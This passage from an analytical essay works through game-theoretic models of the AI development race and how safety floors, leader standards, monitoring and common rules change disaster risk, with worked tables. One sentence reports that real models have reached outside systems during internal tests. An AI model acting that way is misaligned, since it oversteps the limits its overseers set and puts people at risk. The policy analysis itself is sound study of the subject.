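A's safety thus rises with its lead, even without a rule requiring it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found some sign of this in pairs of people who raced over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but raised the chance of a later setback. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, those further ahead were less likely to make the unsafe choice.

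The evidence is weak, though. The researchers looked for this pattern after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also didn't hold after a player's own unsafe choice.

### Adding a floor

Suppose the government sets a floor, f, that every developer must meet. The original model has no such rule, so the derivation below is new and unpublished.

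B still needs a safety level below s − Δ to win. If that is lower than f, B can't legally choose it. A is therefore secure if its safety is no higher than Δ/e, because B doesn't want to undercut it, or if its safety is no higher than f + Δ, because B isn't allowed to. A can choose whichever limit is higher, so the leader can sustain a safety level of

min(1, max(Δ/e, f + Δ))

With a floor of 0.5, A can sustain 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 30%, and both developers score 0.5.

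A floor can help even if it is lower than the safety level A already chooses. Without a rule, A chooses 0.25. A floor of 0.1 would raise A's safety to 0.3, because A would no longer have to worry about B going down to 0.05. The floor matters once it exceeds the level B would choose on its own.

Once the floor matters, the sustainable gap equals A's lead. Each developer needs 15 months to meet a floor of 0.5, so A, which is six months ahead, can spend 21 months on precautions. Each extra month of lead adds a month to the gap until A reaches full safety.

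| A's lead over B | A's safety without a floor | A's safety with a floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Six weeks | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The floor helps most when the race is close. It raises A's safety by half a point when the lead is two weeks and by nothing when the lead is two years, because a lead that long already lets A be fully safe.

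A uses its whole lead for safety here, whereas in the earlier delay calculation it should keep more than half. The results differ because A now knows exactly how far ahead it is and what B will do. If A believes its lead is six months when it is really three, it will choose a safety level of 0.7, and B can win with any level below 0.6.

Once the floor takes effect, enmity no longer appears in the formula, which matters for policies that try to make developers less hostile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a policy to the same model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give a share of extremely large profits from AI to good causes, so the loser of the race misses out on less. Suppose they all promise half, and each thinks money going to these causes is 40% as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, enmity falls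 from 0.8 to 0.5, and A's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

With a floor of 0.5, the clause would add nothing, because A is at 0.7 with or without it. But no government can enforce a floor on both American and Chinese developers. Lower enmity would help more in a race between them, provided each side trusted the other to pay.

### A stricter rule for the leader alone

Suppose the government keeps the floor at 0.5 and also requires A to reach 0.8. A new developer, D, is six weeks behind B, a lead of 0.05 for B. (C is too far behind to affect the race.)

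A's score is now at most 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. B can beat that with any safety level below 0.6, but it also has to stay ahead of D. Since D can't go below the floor of 0.5, B can use its 0.05 lead over D to keep its own safety level at 0.55. B wins with a score of 0.45, and the chance of disaster is 45%, up from 30% without the stricter rule for A.

| Rules | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
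|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.25 | 75% |
| Floor of 0.5 | A | 0.70 | 30% |
| Floor of 0.5, and A must reach 0.8 | B | 0.55 | 45% |
| No floor, but A must reach 0.8 | B | 0.06 | 94% |

The last row is the worst for everyone. With A out of contention, B and D undercut each other on safety until B wins with a safety level of 0.0625. B would have been better off letting A win with a safety level of 0.8, which B values at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But if B became more careful, D would win instead.

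The winner's safety drops as soon as the leader standard exceeds the highest level A can sustain. A still wins at a standard of 0.7, but at 0.71 B wins with safety just under 0.51, so raising the standard by 0.01 cuts the winner's safety by almost 0.2. A regulator who could measure leads only to within a few months would have to set the standard well below A's limit.

A very strict standard for the leader is more dangerous when several followers are close together, because they compete with each other. Without D, if A had to be perfectly safe, B could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, above the 0.7 that A would have chosen under the floor alone. With D in the race, B can choose at most 0.55, however strict A's standard is.

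If the government wants A to reach 0.8, it can raise the floor from 0.5 to 0.6. A can then sustain 0.8 and still win. The higher floor delays B and D by three more months each, but it doesn't let a less careful developer win.

On these assumptions, a separate leader standard of up to 0.7 changes nothing, because A would choose 0.7 anyway. That conclusion depends on a disaster being as bad for A as for anyone else, and on time being the only thing A gives up by taking precautions. A real company might choose less than 0.7 because safeguards are expensive or annoy its customers, and a leader standard could then raise its choice to 0.7 without making it lose the race.

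### When luck helps decide the winner

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this assumption with a probability. If A's score is higher than B's by k, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 10, a score that is 0.1 higher gives a 73% chance of winning. As m grows, the higher score's chance of winning approaches 100%.

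They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. They think a technology race tends to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Once Britain and America were confident that a bomb was feasible, they spent far more money on building it quickly.

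Luck also changes the case for a leader standard. With a floor of 0.5 and A at 0.7, A and B have the same score, so they are equally likely to win. A will want better odds, which it can get by taking less care. The table applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula to A, B and D, with m = 10 and the leads and enmity used above. These calculations are new, since the original model has only two competitors and no minimum standard.

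| Rules | A's safety | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 60% | 75.5% |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.53 | 77% | 47.5% |
| Floor of 0.5, and A must reach 0.6 | 0.60 | 63% | 43.7% |
| Floor of 0.5, and A must reach 0.7 | 0.70 | 38% | 42.3% |
| Floor of 0.5, and A must reach 0.8 | 0.80 | 19% | 44.4% |
| Floor of 0.5, and A must reach 1 | 1.00 | 3% | 48.5% |

B and D stay at the floor in every row that has a floor. Without a leader standard, A goes only slightly above the floor, because it cares much more about winning than about how safe B's or D's system would be. A leader standard can now reduce the risk. The best standard is about 0.68, close to the level that A could sustain when luck played no part. A stricter standard makes A safer but less likely to win, and at 1 the risk is higher than with the floor alone.

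Most of the reduction in risk still comes from the floor, which cuts the chance of disaster by 28 percentage points. The best leader standard cuts it by about five more. A government that can negotiate only one should therefore choose the floor. If it has both, a moderate leader standard is better than a strict one, at least when followers are as close as B and D.

The models described so far also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption suits a race to build a system so powerful that nobody else matters afterwards, but not weakest-link dangers such as biological weapons.

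Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption that only the winner's safety matters by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. With equal weights, safety levels of 0.7 and 0.5 give an overall level of 0.6. They found that the race gets more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because each competitor gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so has less reason to be careful. A model that counts only the winner's safety therefore understates the value of a minimum standard.

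### Should everyone know who is ahead?

A regulator that applies a leader standard tells the whole industry who is ahead. If the standard grows with the lead, rivals can also estimate how far ahead the leader is. In these models, that information can make the race safer or more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, cutting corners can easily make up for a lack of skill. When it is large, skill usually decides the race. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and no floor, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

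| What teams know | μ = 0.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 81% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 79% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Developers can't return to ignorance, though, because they can see how their own systems perform, so their realistic choice is between the last two rows.

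Teams that know only their own capability take risks if they think they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, teams take risks if the race is close. When μ is 2, a close race is more likely than one in which both teams are weak, so publishing capabilities raises the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this warning applies only to very decisive races. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was riskier only when m was above 6. At that level, a score 0.1 higher gives about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, publishing capabilities made the outcome safer, because developers that were far apart stopped competing so hard.

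Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include the race to build long-range nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret, and the US Air Force believed America was far behind. America built quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed America that it was narrowly behind in space, and it joined the race. Both cases fit the theory, but many other things were going on in the Cold War, so they illustrate the model more than they test it.

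If a regulator announced that A was only two weeks ahead of B, both would be tempted to cut corners on safety. A lead that short justifies few extra duties anyway, so the regulator loses little by keeping its estimate private and naming a leader only when the lead is long. A safety floor of 0.5 also limits the harm if the estimate leaks, because no developer can respond by dropping below it.

### More competitors and fewer resources each

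Adding competitors makes the race closer on average. With μ at 0.5, enmity at 0.8 and public capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 79% chance of disaster for two teams and 90% for five. Adding a floor of 0.5 reduces these figures to 33% and 42%. Extra competitors still raise the risk, but the risk for five teams with the floor is well below the risk for two teams without it.

In that model, a new team arrives with its own capability and takes nothing from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that must share scarce resources, such as chips and researchers. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

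They found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Past a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from any catastrophe but would have no chance of winning.

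The number of firms also determines whether extra resources improve safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Government limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three serious competitors, and limits on only the leader's computing power could do the same.

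The floor in the earlier examples specifies a result. A real law might instead require every developer to devote, say, a quarter of its computing power to safety. A quarter of a small developer's computing power may not be enough to make a powerful system safe. Splitting one large developer into five would leave the industry's total computing power for safety unchanged, but the five might all use it for the same basic work. A floor based on results avoids this problem, though small developers may be unable to meet it.

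Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint by a single company. In their model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals slow down too. B also becomes more careful in the example in which A has to reach 0.8 and loses, raising its safety from 0.5 to 0.55. The risk still goes up there because B now wins the race, and B is less careful than A would have been. A leader's commitment therefore works best when it makes rivals more careful and the leader still wins.

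### Handicapping the favourite

A leader standard is a handicap, like the extra weight a strong racehorse carries. Economists have studied handicaps in contests where people spend effort or money for a chance to win a prize. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) surveys this research and reports that contestants often make little effort when their abilities are very unequal. The weaker one has little hope of winning and gives up, so the stronger one can relax.

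Suppose A and B compete for a contract worth $100 million, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effective spending. A uses money more effectively, so each of its dollars counts as much as three of B's. In equilibrium each spends $18.75 million, and A wins 75% of the time. If a handicap on A makes its dollars count the same as B's, each spends $25 million, a third more than before, and each wins half the time.

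The handicap can also be too heavy. If B's dollars counted three times as much as A's, the contest would be as lopsided as before, and both would go back to spending $18.75 million.

Evidence from actual contests points the same way. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* found that a head start for the weaker contestant reduced the stronger one's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, and that the weaker contestant performed significantly better. The effect was larger when the contestants' abilities were further apart. In theoretical work, *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) reports that in two standard kinds of contest, effort falls as the stronger player becomes more likely to be awarded a tie.

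Not every kind of help has this effect. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) notes that head starts usually don't maximise effort, because they partly replace it. If A and B were equally good and the rules credited B with $10 million it hadn't spent, B would cut its own spending from $25 million to $15 million and still win half the time.

Contest organizers usually want more effort, but in an AI race more effort could mean more spending on capability research, which a safety regulator is trying to slow down. Suppose A must wait four and a half months for a licence, and the wait does nothing to make its system safer. Its lead over B falls from six months to six weeks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, A's safety then drops from 0.25 to 0.06 without a floor, and from 0.7 to 0.55 with a floor of 0.5.

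Delaying the leader is therefore a bad standard unless the leader uses the time for safety. If A has to spend four months testing and repairing its system, it gives up part of its lead to make the system safer, whereas four months in a queue only lets B get closer and leaves A less time to be careful.

A handicap is less likely to speed up the race when the leader is very far ahead. If A leads by three years, or 1.2 units, a pointless wait of nine months leaves it 0.9 ahead, which is still more than the enmity of 0.8. A can therefore maintain full safety even without a floor, and B has no reason to reduce its own safety to catch up. With a floor of 0.5, A's safety would begin to fall only once its lead shrank to 15 months.

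Regulators could also change what the developers compete for. If a government gave its largest AI contracts to the developer with the safest system, developers would compete for them by working on safety. Handicapping the favourite, A, would then encourage B to improve its safeguards and would also keep A from relying on its reputation. The government would have to make the contracts valuable enough to rival the prize for being first, and it would need tests that developers couldn't pass just by training for them.

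## What happens when rivals can respond over time?

Real companies watch each other and change their plans, unlike the developers in a one-shot model, who each choose only once. If company A slows down, company B might also slow down or might use the time to catch up, and A can speed up again if it doesn't like the result.

### A race against a rising threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change speed at any moment, where 1 is racing and 0 is a pause. The safety threshold is the highest level of AI capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with at a given time. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing.

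The risk of disaster depends on D, the distance from the threshold up to the frontier. If the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. If the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that rises with D. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Only the frontier matters, so a follower adds no risk however fast it moves.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β:

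profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each company's speed depends only on the current situation. In one, which they call pacing, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader bases its speed on D and its lead, G. If the frontier is level with the threshold, the leader may slow to speed g, so that capability rises no faster than safety. Once the follower has caught up, both continue at that speed.

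The leader holds itself to a stricter standard even though no government requires it to. It holds back because a disaster would destroy its profits, and only the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down. The follower would just fall further behind if it slowed down.

### When is restraint worth it?

The risk of disaster grows as the companies race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing risk.

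Whether restraint can last depends on how the effective hazard compares with the profit growth the companies give up. If both slow from 1 to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the cutoff for the effective hazard is 0.5 when both slow down and 1 when only one does.

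| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and companies that are level can't keep pacing for good |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing can last, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety progress is faster and the companies are more patient. The companies are most tempted to race when the risk is real but modest.

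The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so the companies could end up racing or pacing. Suppose the unit of time is a year. If both companies race from the threshold, the chance of disaster is 33% after six months and 80% after a year. The companies are also extremely impatient, valuing a dollar next year at about five cents, so the numbers illustrate the logic and aren't a forecast.

Suppose the frontier is at the threshold, A is five weeks ahead (a lead of 0.1), and A earns $100 million a year. The first two values below come from Fudenberg and Koh's example, and the third comes from their formula for a leader whose rival will also pace.

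| A's plan | B's plan | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Always race | $34.48 million |
| Pace until B catches up, then race | Always race | $33.96 million |
| Pace | Race until level with A, then pace | $36.99 million |

In the second row, B gains half a unit of capability a year and takes 2.4 months to catch up. A's profit stays at $100 million a year during that time, because its own progress adds as much as B's takes away. After discounting, A earns $15.04 million before the tie. It then races from the threshold, which adds $18.92 million. A gets 2.4 safe months in exchange for its lead, but it would have been slightly better off racing at the start.

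In the third row, B stops racing when it catches up, so the slowdown leads to lasting safety and A is right to slow down. A's best choice therefore depends on what it thinks B will do in 2.4 months, and either belief can be self-fulfilling.

A law triggered only by a developer's position would slow A while A was ahead and lapse when B drew level, as in the second row. In the example, it would cut the chance of disaster within a year from 80% to 64%, but the chance within two years would be above 99% with or without it. A law that also bound B once B reached the frontier would produce the third row.

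### When the leader pauses, and when it doesn't

Fudenberg and Koh plot the leader's choices on a chart, with D along the bottom and the lead up the side. The chart is for a different example, in which safety improves at 0.9 times the racing speed and the effective hazard is just above the upper cutoff.

- **Below the threshold**, both companies race, because there is no danger yet.
- **On the threshold**, the leader slows to speed g while the follower catches up.
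- **A little above it**, the leader may pause completely. The threshold then rises towards the frontier while the follower closes the gap. If the follower arrives first, both wait for safety to catch up.
- **In part of the region above it**, the leader races for a while longer and then pauses. The extra capability earns it more, and the follower needs longer to catch up, but the frontier also stays in danger for longer.
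- **Far above it**, the leader never pauses. Waiting for safety would take so long that the leader would lose too much growth and might well suffer a disaster anyway.

The last case is the most worrying, because the leader has given up on safety when the danger is greatest. Companies that are tied behave the same way. In the worked example, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that they would stop waiting for safety once D passed about 0.65, after roughly 15 months of racing. Self-restraint therefore has to begin before the frontier gets too far ahead of what anyone can control.

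A longer lead can also stop the leader from slowing down, and it never has the opposite effect. Here is the third row of the earlier table again, for different leads:

| A's lead | Time A would pace before B caught up | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 2.4 months | $37.0 million | $34.5 million |
| 3 months | 6 months | $34.8 million | $34.5 million |
| 6 months | 1 year | $33.7 million | $34.5 million |
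| 2 years | 4 years | $33.3 million | $34.5 million |

A paces willingly if its lead is shorter than about three and a half months and races if it is longer. A company gets its reward for slowing down only when its rival catches up and slows down too. With a six-month lead, that is a year away, and A has to give up a larger advantage to get there. (Above the upper cutoff, the danger is high enough that a leader on the threshold paces whatever its lead.)

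Self-interest can therefore lead a company to take fewer precautions as its lead grows, which is the opposite of what a standard that tightens with the lead would require. A company with a long lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, but it may have less reason to. This is an argument for a legal duty that applies mainly to companies with long leads.

### Progress that rivals can't see

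Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Company B learns about company A's models only when A deploys them. Each company paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races permanently if it discovers that the other has sped up.

If detection lags, A can race for months before B finds out. By then A has a lead that B can't close, because B can't go any faster than A. A longer lag gives A a bigger secret lead and a stronger temptation to race.

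The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last. It applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the earlier example but keeps the rate of disaster constant above the threshold.

| Rate of disaster per year above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

If companies keep their models private for three months, for instance, pacing can last at a rate of 0.8 but not at 0.7. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could reassure its rivals by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research group that tests AI models, follow its internal work. This would also benefit the company, because rivals that can see its restraint have less reason to race.

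Real models have already reached outside systems during internal tests, so hidden models are a safety problem as well as a strategic one. The paper's analysis of the lag omits this danger because it assumes that models create no risk until a company deploys them.

Better information can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can't restart once they stop. News that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. If the news travels slowly enough, the companies may never stop, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before its rival followed. If it travels quickly, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second.

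That temptation matters most when the companies only partly trust each other. Suppose A thinks B might be the kind of company that never stops. If news about B arrives slowly, A loses a lot by waiting for proof, so it may stop immediately and hope that B does too. If news arrives somewhat faster, A loses less by waiting and may decide to wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that early stopping can disappear as monitoring improves and return only when monitoring becomes very fast. A modest improvement in inspection could therefore do harm if the government made no further improvements.

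Hidden progress also becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower country about six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a follower that secretly restarts after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

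With the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a follower in time to make cheating unprofitable. However, a follower that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of not being caught in time, so a government that cares about the outcome would want much better odds.

### Racing for a prize

Restraint by one company looks less promising in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). The paper models three equal companies competing during the AI Futures Project's critical period, which ends when AI beats top experts. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

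A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all of them. When they move at the same speed, each contributes a third of the industry's risk. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start raises a company's odds of beating a rival by about 8%, so a company one year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

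Slowing down gives safety research more time, but each company also has reasons to hurry. Gan expresses them as a hurdle, the amount of risk that one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

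- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because money sooner is worth more than money later.
- The shared hazard adds 0.5%, because each company counts only the part of the danger that falls on itself.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%.

Suppose the industry has a 25% chance of surviving the period. A racing company would accept another month of delay only if that raised the chance to about 27%. Under a rule that set the same research share for every company, chosen to maximise their combined value, a rise to 25.06% would be enough, because no company loses ground when they all slow down together.

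| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is close to a long pause because it leaves less than a thousandth of computing power for capability research. It would lose most of its benefit if a foreign rival or impatient voters limited the delay to a year.

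These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example, and nobody has measured how strong the contest is. Gan set its strength so that companies would spend 50% on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, given its other assumptions, but it can't show that the prize is why companies race this hard.

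The share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest or the shared hazard is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the difference, while removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%, and the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%.

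### One company's restraint against a common rule

Suppose one of the three companies commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses. Gan compares the result with applying the same limit to all three:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one company is bound | Risk if all three are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
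| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company acting alone achieves 27–30% of what the common rule would, somewhat less than its one-third share of the industry. Its rivals slow down a little, but if the prize were smaller, small cuts by one company would make the others speed up.

At a research share of 0.06%, the restrained company takes 69 months to finish, while its rivals take about 20 by Gan's formulas. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Few companies would keep such a promise, and even a voluntary pledge by all three would fail, since each could gain by breaking it.

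A minimum standard for safety spending has a different weakness. If every company must spend more of its computing power on safety, the work becomes less dangerous, and the companies respond by going faster:

| Safety share required of everyone | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
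| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a quarter of their computing power going to safety, the companies spend the rest on capability research and leave none for serving customers. Real companies wouldn't go that far, because the model ignores the money customers would have paid during the period. If the companies had kept research at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, by the same formulas. The faster research cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement. A floor on safety effort still helps a great deal, but a regulator should expect to lose some of the benefit unless it also limits the speed of research.

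Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised audits and oversight but no limit on how fast they develop AI. The audits could reduce risk by making companies do more safety work, within the limits shown in the table above. But they don't change the reward for arriving first, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race, and writing its four layers into law wouldn't either.

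That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumption that a company changes speed only when the rewards or the risks change. A real auditor who found a serious problem might embarrass a company into delaying a release. Gan does not try to measure how good the audits will be.

The other way to slow the race in the model is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them closer to danger, so they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The calculation also covers only loss of control over AI, but publishing the findings could help people who want to build weapons.

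### Why do the models disagree?

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports a slowdown by the leader alone, at least until the follower catches up. Gan's supports a common rule from the start. They differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about which companies create the risk. If only the frontier is dangerous, A can remove all of the risk by slowing down, and B does no harm by racing to catch up. If each company adds a third of the risk, A can remove at most its own third by acting alone.

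The rewards differ too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies earn profits continuously, so a leader that slows down keeps selling its product and can speed up again later. In Gan's contest, a company that arrives late has probably lost the prize for good. Gan's companies also choose their research shares only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint by slowing down later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that reward is what makes pacing worthwhile for the leader.

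Fudenberg and Koh's account fits the danger of an uncontrollable system, which will probably appear at the frontier first. If safety research can catch up before followers reach the same level, the leader's restraint may be enough. It isn't enough for weakest-link dangers such as biological weapons.

Even in the model that supports restraint by the leader, the restraint doesn't depend on rank. A capability trigger, a single rule that nobody may push capability above the safety threshold, would have the same effect there. It would slow A immediately and leave B free until B reached the threshold.

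### Adding a standard that depends on the lead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a government could limit the speed of the leader, A, according to both D and the size of A's lead. On the threshold, the limit would be g whatever the lead, because going faster creates risk. The lead would determine how long the limit applied to A alone, before B caught up. B closes the gap at a speed of 1 − g, so if g were ½, A alone would be limited for twice as long as its lead.

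Such a law would be needed most when the lead is long. In the example, A already wants to pace if it is three months ahead and expects B to join in. If it is six months ahead, pacing costs it $0.8 million for every $100 million of annual profit, and the cost never exceeds about $1.1 million, or 3% of what racing is worth. A penalty slightly larger than that would lead A to pace. The cost is this low only if A can count on the same limit applying to B later.

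A cap on A's research share would add a lead-dependent rule to Gan's model. The example here uses the earlier smooth curve, which makes the leader wait for a third of its lead, and assumes that A complies by doing less capability research throughout the period. The next table uses Gan's formulas and published results. This extension is rough because the companies in the original model start level, and it assumes that A's rivals stay at 50% when the rule binds only A.

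| A's lead | Required delay | A's research share | Risk if only A slows down | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 days | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 35% | 74% | 71% |
| 1 year | 4 months | 25% | 72% | 66% |

A rule for the leader alone barely reduces the risk here, even with a one-year lead. Applying the same limit to everyone reduces it about three times as much and leaves A's lead roughly intact. If the government wants to use America's lead over China to buy time, these figures are a reason to slow all the leading American companies together.

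How the government slows leading developers also matters while China keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, the monthly risk cap and the rule about using older models for research, make the leading country's systems safer but raise the risk to the world. Both slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up and its systems are very capable but less carefully built. Reserving computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly over time and avoids this problem.

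A country can also slow down only so far on its own. A leader six months ahead has to keep devoting about 0.9% of its computing power to capability research to be sure of keeping its lead. If it devoted 0.5% to capability research and a quarter to safety, it would lose the lead after about 20 months. The ideal common rule for companies allows only 0.06% for capability research, so America couldn't follow it for the full 69 months unless China slowed down too.
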